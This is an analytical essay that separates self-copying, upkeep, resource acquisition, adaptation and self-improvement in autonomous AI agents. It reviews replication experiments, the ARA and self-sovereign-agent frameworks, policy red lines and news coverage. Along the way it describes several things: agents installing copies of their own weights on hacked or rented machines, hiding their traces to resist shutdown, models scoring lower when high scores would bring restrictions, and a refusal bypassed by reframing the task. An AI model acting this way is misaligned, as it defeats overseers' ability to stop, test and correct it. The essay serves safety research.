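# Replication, adaptation and self-improvement as separable capabilities of autonomous AI agents

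## Five things an autonomous agent may or may not be able to do

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work towards a goal over many steps. A long-standing worry about such systems is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Accounts of such an agent usually combine several abilities: it copies itself to other machines, keeps running there, covers its own expenses, evades attempts to remove it and grows more capable. But ordinary software has long had some of these abilities individually, and an agent can be good at one while failing badly at the others.

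### What an agent consists of

Training a language model produces a very large file of numbers, the weights, and whoever holds that file can run the model. On its own, the model only turns inputs into outputs. The scaffolding, or harness, is the program around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Much of the scaffolding can be plain text. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide to a popular open-source agent framework, describes a file named SOUL.md that the agent reads at the start of every session. The file sets out the agent's personality, values and communication style. An agent also needs accounts (logins, keys, some means of payment) and a computer with suitable chips and enough storage.

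The components differ in size. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, puts the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model at about a terabyte. The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, or about one twenty-millionth of that.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, list the prompts, weights and harness as the parts of a complete copy of an agent, and their agents also had to set up the software that runs the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has nearly the same list: weights, application code and runtime environment. These parts are enough for a copy to start, but it needs more to carry on the original's work. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, add keys, policies and memory. Memory can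 matter a great deal. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent, Ada, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, whose whole identity sits in an external document and a store of past sessions. Copying the weights without these would produce an ordinary Claude Sonnet.

An agent cannot copy computing hardware, so it has to find another machine. For the largest model that Air and colleagues copied, with about 119 gigabytes of weights, that meant a server with two high-end data-centre chips. An agent can easily copy an account password, but if two installations use the same account, both stop when the provider closes it.

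Strictly speaking, an agent can copy itself only if it holds its own weights. Many agents do not. They send each request through a programming interface (API) to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which runs the model on its own machines. Such an agent can still multiply by sending its few text files to a new server, downloading the public framework and connecting to the same model. Because this is easy, eggsyntax expects to see it sooner than the copying of weights. However, it copies only the agent's scaffolding, and every copy depends on a supplier that can cut it off, unless the agent switches to another. An agent built on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has to move a far larger file to a far better machine, but no supplier can then withdraw the model.

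### The five capabilities

Self-copying means installing a working copy of an agent's own weights and scaffolding on another machine. The obvious test is to switch off the original and see whether the copy still answers and acts. Air and colleagues count a run as a success when the new installation answers requests, and treat it as a separate, stricter achievement when that installation produces another. A backup script can copy in this way by sending a server's entire contents, itself included, to a second machine every night and starting the copy there. But it cannot pay for or repair the second machine, and it will keep failing once someone changes the password.

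Upkeep is the work of keeping an installation running: fixing faults, renewing accounts and replacing failed machines. One could test for it by leaving the installation alone for some weeks, letting a disk fill up and a security certificate expire, and checking what still works. The eggsyntax essay proposes a week-long trial of this sort and treats further copying as a separate measurement. A well-run web server is good at upkeep but never spreads. Its monitoring software restarts crashed programs, renews certificates and moves work off broken hardware.

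Upkeep is broader than what malware analysts call "persistence", which means surviving a restart or clean-up of one machine. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication in language models, grades persistence in roughly that sense. Its scale runs from a program that stops when the process that started it stops, to one embedded in the hardware. It grades replication on a separate scale, which begins with copying a file. A program could therefore score high on one scale and zero on the other.

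The third capability, resource acquisition, covers money, computing power and accounts, whether the agent earns them, receives them as a gift or steals them. One test is to give an agent a small fixed budget and check later whether it controls more than it started with. Qu and colleagues set a harder condition, which they call self-funding. Over a chosen period, the agent's expected revenue must at least equal its operating cost, including the cost of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent with a generous sponsor could pass the first test and have all the computing power it needs, but still fail the second. A trading program can meet the harder condition for years while using one method on one market, with no means of installing itself anywhere else.

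Tactical adaptation means changing one's methods to get past an obstacle or countermeasure, with general ability unchanged. Any agent does this to some degree. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it in the definition of an agent, which must "adaptively perform tasks" with several steps and uncertain outcomes. For a useful test, evaluators therefore need to block the agent's current method in a way it has not met before, see whether it finds another, and check that its scores on unrelated tasks have not changed. For example, a spam program may reword its messages until some get past a filter, without getting better at anything else.

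Finally, capability growth is a lasting rise in what the agent can do across many tasks. To demonstrate it, evaluators need to test the agent on a broad set of unfamiliar problems before and after the supposed improvement, and again later to see whether the gain has lasted. A model in training improves in this way without copying itself or earning money. Engineers supply all its computing and also make the improvements, so the example shows growth that the agent doesn't bring about itself. When each improvement helps to produce the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

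Other writers divide the subject differently, often combining capabilities that these five categories separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to create or maintain copies or variants of oneself, which covers copying, upkeep and some adaptation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence on eight properties. It has separate entries for autonomous replication and self-preservation, but none for earning money or self-improvement. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists self-replication and self-improvement separately among the possible sources of loss of control.

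Qu and colleagues go furthest towards treating the capabilities as separable. They describe a sequence in which an agent first works with tools at a sponsor's expense, then funds itself, then replicates across hosts, and finally learns to modify its own strategies and code. This is a reasonable guess about the likely order, but agents need not follow it. In Air and colleagues' experiments, agents installed working copies on machines the researchers had provided, without earning anything.

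### What an agent can do, what it tends to do and what it is for

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account of capability, in which a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Whether it tries depends on its propensities, which are systematic tendencies in its behaviour.

A model's measured success rate at replication depends on whether the experiment counts only its ability to replicate or also its tendency to try. When Air and colleagues had the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B try to break into a test server and copy itself there, it refused in 77 of 124 runs. Nine of the other 47 runs ended with a working copy. The researchers exclude refusals because they want to measure capability, which gives a success rate of 19%. Including refusals lowers it to 7%. Ability and tendency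 can also change separately over time. Air and colleagues cite a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that measured self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempt in any of its evaluations.

One reason to study capability first is that propensity is easy to change. Air and colleagues got past Qwen's refusals by presenting the same task as an exercise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) relies on this flexibility to move a model along scales from −3 to +3 by changing the instructions at the start of its session. A model with a reassuring propensity in one set-up may therefore behave differently under the next user's instructions.

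But capability is also hard to measure, because evaluators can observe only performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks because their propensities differed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Success on a task is therefore stronger evidence that a system has a capability than failure is that it lacks one.

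An agent's ability to copy itself is separate from the aim that the copying serves. In eggsyntax's example, a user named Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and it does so while she sleeps. Nothing has gone wrong in this case, but the same steps taken by an agent that runs cryptocurrency scams would spread the scams. The aim doesn't have to come from the agent. A criminal group could release a self-copying agent on purpose, which Air and colleagues treat as a separate threat from an agent that acts on its own initiative. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. Evidence that an agent can copy itself is relevant only to the first requirement.

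### Whether a copy with a different model is still a copy

Suppose an agent installs a different model on the next machine. Has it copied itself? The case is a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 run on their makers' servers and could not send their own weights anywhere, so in Air and colleagues' experiments they installed Qwen's. (Some agents in the same experiments fetched Qwen's weights from a public website when they could have copied them from the host machine. That makes no difference to identity, because the file is the same.)

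*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) approaches the question from law, because courts need to know which AI did what before they can hold anyone responsible. It points out that whoever copies an agent must choose whether to copy only the weights, the weights and their standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far as well. It also compares an agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one by one. An agent may receive new weights, then new instructions, then a new history, with no obvious moment at which it becomes a different agent. The paper identifies an agent by continuity in its pursuit of goals. By that standard, an agent that sends its weights out of a laboratory without its memory and context may not have escaped. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, likewise holds that users talk to a virtual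 entity tied to a thread of memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware it runs on.

If an agent is defined by its memory and character, it might be able to move between models. *Persona self-replication experiment* reports an attempt at this. The experimenters took a persona prompt that had circulated online and was full of talk about "becoming", and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to hold the persona firmly. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what a successor should preserve. The experimenters used 50 conversations based on this specification to train a fresh GPT-4o and a quite different model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In the final test, the original saw pairs of answers, one its own and one a successor's, and had to pick its own. It was right 26 times out of 50 against the Llama successor, no better than chance.

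The successor's likeness to the original probably came mostly from the persona's prompt, which it had during the test, and little from its new weights. When the GPT-4o successor had to answer without the prompt, the original told the two apart 49 times out of 50. An untrained GPT-4o with the prompt misled the original even more thoroughly than the trained successors did. The test also measured only manner of speech, so a Llama model that talks like its predecessor may still be unable to do what its predecessor did.

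For judging danger, it is more useful to ask whether the new installation can do what the old one did, including make the next copy, than whether it is the same agent. Opus 4.6 installed a working Qwen model in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, whereas that Qwen model, in a somewhat different set-up, succeeded in 19%, so Opus had produced a much poorer copier than itself. It makes sense to reserve "self-copying" for cases where an agent installs its own weights, and to describe the other case as one agent setting up another. Identity matters more for propensity, since an agent whose goals concern its own survival might see no point in installing a different model.

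People who accept these distinctions still disagree about which capabilities make an agent dangerous. Some think the danger comes from having all of them together, because any missing capability gives defenders a way to stop the agent. Others think self-copying is dangerous even when the other capabilities are weak, since many poor copies can do damage and be hard to remove. Still others consider rising capability the greater danger, because even without spreading beyond its developer's machines, a system could become too capable for anyone to control.

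## How self-copying and self-improvement came to be discussed as one danger

The best-known early argument that machines could improve themselves did not involve copying. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This could all take place in one building, with a single machine running at a time. Good did worry about control, and wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo prints this condition in full, though other writers often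 leave it out.

The mathematician John von Neumann had linked reproduction with improvement even earlier. In the late 1940s he wondered why machines seem able to build only things simpler than themselves, while living organisms reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his answer that there must be a critical size. Machines below that size produce offspring simpler than themselves, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". An exact copy falls between these cases, because it is neither simpler nor better than the original.

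By 2015, writers on AI risk were mentioning the number of AIs and their intelligence together. A passage on the computer scientist Yampolskiy's blog (2015) describes a moment when artificial general intelligences "rapidly become far more numerous or intelligent". The suggested causes include a breakthrough that lets them run on much less hardware, which would mainly increase their number, and software that improves itself faster and faster, which would mainly increase their intelligence.

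### The wording of the Asilomar principle and the Beijing red line

The same pairing appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that grew out of a conference and gathered several thousand signatures. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity".

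The principle covers any system that does either of two things: improve itself, which raises quality, or replicate itself, which raises quantity. It does not imply that the two abilities come together. But its title is "Recursive Self-Improvement", so anyone who reads only the titles will take copying to be part of self-improvement, or miss it altogether. The word "designed", read strictly, also excludes a system that learns to copy itself as a by-product of general training, which is how today's models acquired the skill. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) repeated the principle word for word, including its title.

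Scientists from China and the West went further at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts self-copying and self-improvement under one red line, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement". Under this rule, an AI system must not be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule also covers exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

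Here the concern is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and a prohibition replaces the demand for safety measures. The extra sentence also blurs the boundary between copying and improving, since an agent that builds a new system of equal ability has, strictly speaking, neither copied nor improved itself. The signatories gave power seeking and cyberattacks separate red lines, however, even though both are ways to acquire resources.

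Taken literally, the rule oddly forbids some copying that a human has approved. In the example of Alice, who tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server and goes to bed, the agent breaks the rule because it has her approval but not her assistance.

A year later the World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement in a discussion of red lines. The Forum's examples were unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction. It did not mean the list to be complete, but the list no longer included self-improvement.

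### How a paper about copying cites Asilomar

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could install a working copy of themselves on a device they had access to. Their introduction says that the Asilomar principles, endorsed by Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among others, warn that the ability to self-replicate and self-improve is "sufficient for AI to outsmart the human species one day".

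The principles contain no such warning. Principle 22 joins the two abilities with "or", where Pan and colleagues use "and". It calls for safeguards but makes no prediction, and nothing in it corresponds to "sufficient" or "outsmart". The next sentence of the introduction mentions only self-replication, describing it as one of the few red lines that international statements commonly list. Readers reach the experiments having been told that famous scientists expect self-replication and self-improvement together to end human superiority, though the paper doesn't test self-improvement.

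Pan and colleagues use a much more careful definition for their experiments, in which a run succeeds if the system creates a separate, running copy with the same functionality as the original. A perfect result therefore leaves the agent as capable as before. Uncontrolled copying may still be a grave danger, as they believe, but the argument for that has to rest on what copies could do and how hard they would be to remove.

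### "Self-replicating AI" in the headlines of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic published separate warnings about self-copying and self-improvement, four months apart. The post on self-improvement, "When AI Builds Itself", appeared in June. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) and Scientific American both reported it as a warning about AI systems building their own successors, and neither described a model moving to another machine.

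The technology site Sify covered the same post in *Anthropic Fears AI Could Self-Replicate, Leaving Humans in the Dust* (Bordoloi, 2026). The article explains the idea correctly, but its headline is about self-replication, which is a different ability.

Anthropic's warning about copying came on October 12, when Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. They expect small models to reach the necessary level by the end of the year if these models "improve at their historical rate". This phrase, which is easy to misunderstand, refers to improvement that comes from developers training and releasing better models, while a copy already running on a TV box would stay the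 same.

Most of the October coverage discussed only copying. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) explained that the researchers had looked at whether models could find vulnerable devices, copy themselves onto them and continue spreading without human help. The headlines *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) used the plain verb "copy", which leaves little room for confusion. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) made the distinction most clearly, stating that whether a model can spread to other devices "is a different question from a model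 improving itself".

Other headlines dropped different qualifications. Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026) has "will" where Zhou and Freeman wrote "may". The Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* omits the devices and the word "small", so it could refer to any model, including the most powerful.

There is little sign that reporters in October mistook copying for self-improvement. The problem is more that one word is now used for both. Sify's article on the October post, *Anthropic's Self-Replicating AI Warning* (Bordoloi, 2026), has much the same headline as its article on the June post, so a regular reader could reasonably think Anthropic had issued the same warning twice.

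### What the confusion costs

Discussing self-copying and self-improvement as one danger may lead people to take a model's ability to copy itself as evidence of runaway intelligence. A thousand copies of a small model can do more work than one, but each copy is no more capable than the original.

The most capable models are currently harder to copy because they are very large. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that anything as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could not feasibly replicate itself at present, given the resources it would need. The small replicators that Zhou and Freeman have in mind are models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, so it is a mistake to read their result as a sign that the most capable systems are about to escape.

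Self-improvement inside a laboratory may also be dangerous, even if nothing escapes. Anthropic told the public that recursive self-improvement could increase the risk of humans losing control of the technology, and Good's condition about docility concerned a machine that had not escaped. Bordoloi reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. Claude does this work on the company's own systems and at the company's request, so someone who watches only for escaping copies would see no problem. Even the Beijing red line allows it, as long as people approve and assist.

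The two dangers also call for different remedies. After the October experiments, Anthropic recommended making systems harder for replicators to spread through and preparing for a world in which they are "here to stay". After the June post, it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. Better security on TV boxes would not slow laboratory research, and people would still have the open-weight models they had already downloaded if frontier development paused.

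A reader who thinks of "self-replicating AI" as a single prediction may also take criticism of one claim as a reason to dismiss both. The Dispute Index reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the October experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. One problem was that the emulated devices could not hold the model controlling the copying, so the researchers ran it on another machine. These are serious points about copying, but they don't bear on whether AI can speed up AI research.

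### The case for treating them together

There are still good reasons to discuss the two together, since both make control harder to regain. Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator spread over many devices has no central point at which to shut it off. A system that keeps improving may become too capable for its overseers to understand or correct. This shared effect may be reason enough for scientists to list the two as one item when drawing up a short list of things governments should not allow.

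A general model may also gain both abilities at once. Copying an agent takes programming and system administration, and improving one takes programming and research, so training that strengthens a model's programming should help with both. Pan and colleagues found that success at copying rose with general ability. A laboratory that sees one of these abilities appear therefore has reason to test for the other. But the finding is not evidence that copying makes a model more capable.

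Evolution could link self-copying to self-improvement. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that spread by copying a few text files, warns that evolutionary dynamics could make such a threat escalate quickly. If the files change a little from copy to copy, the versions that spread best will become the most common, without anyone planning the change. However, this selection rewards whatever helps an agent spread, which could be better disguise or lower running costs rather than broader ability. The essay does not consider these agents a likely existential threat.

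Zhang and colleagues connect self-copying and self-improvement on more theoretical grounds. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carries a description of itself and uses it to build the next machine. A system with a complete description of itself could use it to build a duplicate, or revise it to build something better. They argue that fully autonomous self-improvement needs this kind of self-knowledge, and they find no evidence that current language models have it.

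This argument doesn't carry over to the copying that agents do now. An agent can send its weights to another machine without knowing what the numbers in the file do. Zhang and colleagues note that copying a file depends on the operating system's copy command, so it falls short of self-reproduction in von Neumann's sense. The case for linking self-copying and self-improvement therefore justifies watching for both, but not treating evidence of one as evidence of the other.

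### Recent papers that separate them

In recent work, Zhang and colleagues make finer distinctions, using a scale that also comes from Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification, in which a system changes its own code without necessarily getting better. Their example is the polymorphic virus, which copies itself and rewrites its code so that security software will not recognise it, but does not improve. The next level is weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better within a fixed method and the gains shrink over time. The highest level is strong self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving.

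The mathematician Klainerman (2026) draws a similar line from a sceptical position in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved within a framework people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, goes further by modifying its own software, and some of its changes help it make later ones. Klainerman does not think either comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Klainerman uses self-replication only as an analogy. Living things reproduce and evolve without scientists redesigning them, and an AI system would need the same independence to keep improving by itself.

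Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, aim to separate claims that are "often bundled together". They treat persistence as one condition for danger from an autonomous system and discuss recursive improvement elsewhere in the paper. They ask for separate evidence for each step from an initial failure to a catastrophe, since support for one step "does not automatically support the entire pathway". Their section on propagation is about how the consequences of a failure spread. If many institutions depend on the same model, an error can spread through all of them without the model copying itself.

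## The view that the danger lies in having all the capabilities together

If an agent cannot copy itself, defenders can switch off the machine it runs on. If it cannot pay for its computing, they can put pressure on whoever does. If it copies itself and earns well but always works the same way, one countermeasure may defeat every copy. An agent with all these abilities has no such obvious weak point, so people who hold this view watch for the moment when an agent gains the last one it lacks.

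The capabilities also strengthen one another. Money buys computing, computing runs more copies, and the copies earn more money. An agent that has all the capabilities may also need less skill at any particular task to be dangerous. Beth Barnes, co-founder of the evaluation group METR, gives the example of many copies of a model running a persuasion campaign (*AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Filan, 2024). If the copies couldn't exchange messages or keep notes, they would have to be extraordinarily persuasive, or coordinate without communicating, to do serious harm. Copies that can build up resources, make plans and learn from each other's experience could do it with much more ordinary skill. Barnes therefore expects AI without these constraints to become very destructive before AI with them does.

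### The 2023 pilot study

Researchers at METR, which began as ARC Evals within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, introduced the concept of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) used the term for a cluster of capabilities: acquiring resources, creating copies of oneself and adapting to novel challenges "in the wild". The paper's more detailed list has four abilities, one of which combines an agent installing itself with improving itself, so the concept included both copying and improvement from the start. ARA did not require escape, so an agent released on purpose could qualify as well as one that had stolen its own weights.

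The researchers singled out this cluster partly because evaluations become much less informative once an agent has it. Evaluators have limited time and money to test what a model can do with different prompts and tools. Barnes told Filan that an agent with billions of dollars and many copies of itself could do far more of this testing, and might discover that it can do something the evaluators had concluded it couldn't, such as design a biological weapon. Barnes called this worry "a combination of the ARA and the AI research", since it depends on the agent getting better performance out of itself as well as spreading.

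For the pilot, the team built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks. Pan and colleagues describe two of the tasks that concern replication. In one, the agent had to write a new language-model agent that used OpenAI's API, which produces scaffolding but no weights. In the other, it had to write a script that would restart the agent whenever its virtual machine rebooted, which is persistence in the narrow sense malware analysts use. No task covered the whole process from earning money to producing a working copy.

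The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They ran on 2023 models, so the results are dated, and the team did not think the results ruled out ARA in the next generation of models. ARC Evals called the work a "pilot study" of evaluations that could give early warning of dangerous capabilities.

### Wijk's definition

The pilot had no exact threshold for how capable an agent must be to count. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals, tentatively proposed a fuller definition in a personal capacity.

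Wijk's agent starts in an unmonitored data centre. It has a virtual machine for running code, internet access, a copy of its own weights and scaffolding, and some money. How it got there is a separate question. It must fund and create replicas of itself and become "plausibly resilient to opposition". Wijk lists five things that this involves, and explains resilience separately.

| What the agent must do | Capability involved |
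|---|---|
| Earn more than it spends on its upkeep and computing | Resource acquisition |
| Use the money to obtain more computing power | Resource acquisition |
| Install its weights and scaffolding on new systems and deal with bugs | Self-copying and some upkeep |
| Research, experiment and adapt when conditions change | Tactical adaptation, possibly some capability growth |
| Combine these to make replicas with roughly the same starting resources | All of the above |
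| Be hard to detect, or able to get computing in several different ways | Tactical adaptation or resource acquisition |

Each replica must start with about as much money as the original did, so an agent that only covers its own costs would fail the requirement about starting resources. Upkeep appears only as an expense and an occasional bug, and no clause requires an installation to still be running six months later.

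Wijk makes four assumptions so that evaluators can test for ARA in a laboratory. All are conservative, because they make the threshold easier to reach and so lead evaluators to raise the alarm too early rather than too late. An agent only has to get from one copy to a few, and evaluators assume that it could then make many. It only has to be plausibly resilient, since nobody can safely test whether it would survive a police investigation. Where a realistic test would be dangerous or illegal, the agent works under favourable circumstances. It only has to cope with "reasonable distributional shifts", meaning moderate differences between the conditions it meets and those it was trained for.

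Wijk gives several rough guides to what is reasonable. One is the amount of change to expect in a year, so an agent trained on data from 2023 should still manage in 2024. Another is that the change should cost society meaningfully less than $1 billion to make and adjust to. A third is the adjustment an agent would need if it had been built for another job, such as making money legally for a company, and now had to replicate. For example, a website it relies on might close, a spam filter might start catching its emails, a competitor might launch the same product and reduce its profits, or its own scaffolding might have a fault. The agent should be able to handle a few such problems at once.

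An agent can meet Wijk's definition even if it couldn't survive larger changes, such as all internet activity requiring biometric proof of a human user, or every bank making its customers appear in person for important transactions. This limits the claim that an agent with all the capabilities has no weak point. Wijk's agent can survive ordinary change and fairly cheap countermeasures, but a society frightened enough to spend several billion dollars might still stop it.

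To be plausibly resilient, the agent must show either that it can hide its traces or that it could obtain computing power in several ways, for instance from companies in different countries. The argument for hiding is that a group of AI agents may leave fewer traces than a human organisation because the agents have no bodies and do not quarrel or inform on each other. The argument for having several sources is that defenders looking for one pattern cannot easily find copies that behave differently and run in different places. Wijk was not confident that either ability would be enough, and admitted knowing little about the subject.

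### Three tiers of tasks

Deciding whether an agent meets this definition would take expensive trials and many judgement calls, so Wijk also sketched simpler tasks in three tiers.

The first contains seven tasks that almost any agent capable of ARA should manage. They include opening an email account and a cloud account, finding the addresses of two people who recently joined a company, installing the small open-weight model GPT-J on a rented server and fixing a minor bug in a web-browsing tool. These test whether an agent can navigate the web, maintain a basic installation and get past simple obstacles, but not whether it can earn money or recover from a serious setback. Wijk considered success on all of them far from sufficient. Air and colleagues' experiments showed that agents have since gone well past this level.

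The second tier has 11 borderline tasks. Some test earning or stealing, such as building a booking website for a client paying about $2,000, or obtaining a simulated student's password by deception. Others test difficult parts of replication, such as splitting a model that is too large for one chip across eight. Still others test general tools for overcoming new obstacles, such as training a small vision model or improving an agent's scaffolding to solve more school mathematics problems. An agent could fail some of these tasks and still be capable of ARA, because it might find another route. But Wijk thought that success on even a few would justify a thorough investigation, and suggested that developers could commit to not training any model that passed a certain share, such as half, of a more detailed set of tasks at this level.

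The tasks in the third tier are beyond the threshold. They include setting up a data centre and running thousands of copies there, raising at least $1 million for a start-up without revealing that the founder is an AI, and writing a complete web browser. Another task is to improve a language-model agent by training it, which includes planning the training, gathering the data, running the training and checking the results. The agent being tested passes if it achieves more than half the improvement that ARC Evals could make in a month.

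An agent can therefore meet the definition without being able to improve itself, even though the possibility of self-improvement is part of the reason for fearing it. Wijk's statement of the risk describes AI systems that adapt "through research and self-improvement" and might make themselves better at designing biological weapons. Yet the modest forms of self-improvement are only borderline tasks, which an agent may fail, and the hardest form is beyond the threshold. Even success on the hardest task would be ambiguous, since Wijk noted that a system much smarter than GPT-4 might pass by training GPT-4 to imitate it, while being unable to improve itself much.

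### From sponsored tool to self-sovereign agent

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues described a similar combination, which they call a self-sovereign agent, with four properties. Such an agent works without real-time human oversight (operational independence) and covers its own costs without a fixed sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down (persistence). It also changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as conditions change (adaptive capability).

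Persistence in this sense covers self-copying and part of upkeep, while adaptive capability is mostly tactical adaptation. As with ARA, nothing in the definition requires a lasting rise in general ability. But Qu and colleagues treat independence as a matter of degree, where Wijk looks for a threshold. They divide it into four levels, each of which removes a weak point of the level before:

- At Level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment. Stopping the program or revoking its credentials ends the matter.
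- At Level 2, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account. Whoever closes that can stop the agent, however much money it has.
- At Level 3, the agent treats every machine as disposable and continues as a line of copies, provided that new ones appear faster than defenders remove the old. A change in platform rules or the loss of a market can still hurt the whole line.
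- At Level 4, the agent proposes changes to its own strategies, tools and code, tests them, installs them and reverses any that make things worse.

This is a better argument for the combined view than a single threshold is, because it identifies what defenders lose at each step. It also doesn't depend on the agent turning against anyone. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets the agent's top-level goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and that the agent never rewrites it. They worry that an agent pursuing revenue may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, and that by then the developer may have lost interest or disappeared.

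### Whether an agent needs the whole set

Wijk raised a difficulty for the combined view while explaining the first tier of tasks. An agent might not need to set up its own replicas, because it could hire people to do it. One of the borderline tasks tests this kind of skill by having the agent manage a graphic designer to deliver a website. If the agent can pay people to set up replicas, it can presumably pay them for repairs too, and a generous sponsor could make earning unnecessary. The five capabilities then look more like jobs that somebody has to do than abilities the agent itself must have. Some jobs are easier to hand over than others, but an agent that lacks several of the capabilities could still be dangerous if people are willing to fill the gaps.

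Existing projects do not follow the order of the four levels neatly, either. Spore.fun, which began in 2024, lets agents reproduce, evolve and compete in a shared environment. According to Qu and colleagues, most projects of this kind still rely on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and a change in a platform's policy could ruin them. Such agents can have something like Level 3 copying and Level 4 adaptation without the secure income that should have come first.

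Ownership of the money complicates the order further. Copies might each keep their own money, share a wallet with the developer, or pay the developer a share of their surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that profit the developer to appear earlier than fully independent copies. With a shared wallet, the developer can hinder the copies by withdrawing the funds, so the first agents to earn money and multiply may have the central weak point that copying is supposed to remove.

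The capabilities also do not always strengthen one another. Qu and colleagues report that attempts at self-improvement can damage abilities an agent already had, and that changing an agent's memory, prompts or strategies without causing new faults is an unsolved problem. An agent that rewrites its tools to get past a new security check might break the part that pays its bills. Adding self-improvement to its other capabilities would then shorten the time it could keep running.

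An agent that had all the capabilities and used them well would still be harder to stop than one with only some of them. But these difficulties make the full combination a poor marker of where danger begins, since an agent with some of the capabilities and outside help may be more dangerous than one that has them all but uses them badly.

### Was ARA a measure or a threat?

Some researchers object that ARA was mainly meant as a benchmark, not as a prediction of how disaster would happen. They say it roughly correlates with other dangerous abilities but is more concrete and easier to measure. In their view, people later mistook it for a threat in its own right, and it isn't a very convincing one. A rogue agent would have to operate at the margins of society, constantly evading detection, with far less computing power than the leading laboratories. Meanwhile, companies would be deliberately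 giving millions of other models sensitive work, including AI research, and any of those models might have bad goals too.

Pan and colleagues' account of ARA shows signs of this shift. They introduce ARA as a "threat model" and say that self-replication is an essential step in it. They then quote Anthropic's version, which covers whether a model can make progress towards accumulating resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving humans and "surviving autonomously", but does not mention copying. Two organisations could therefore both report on ARA while testing for rather different things.

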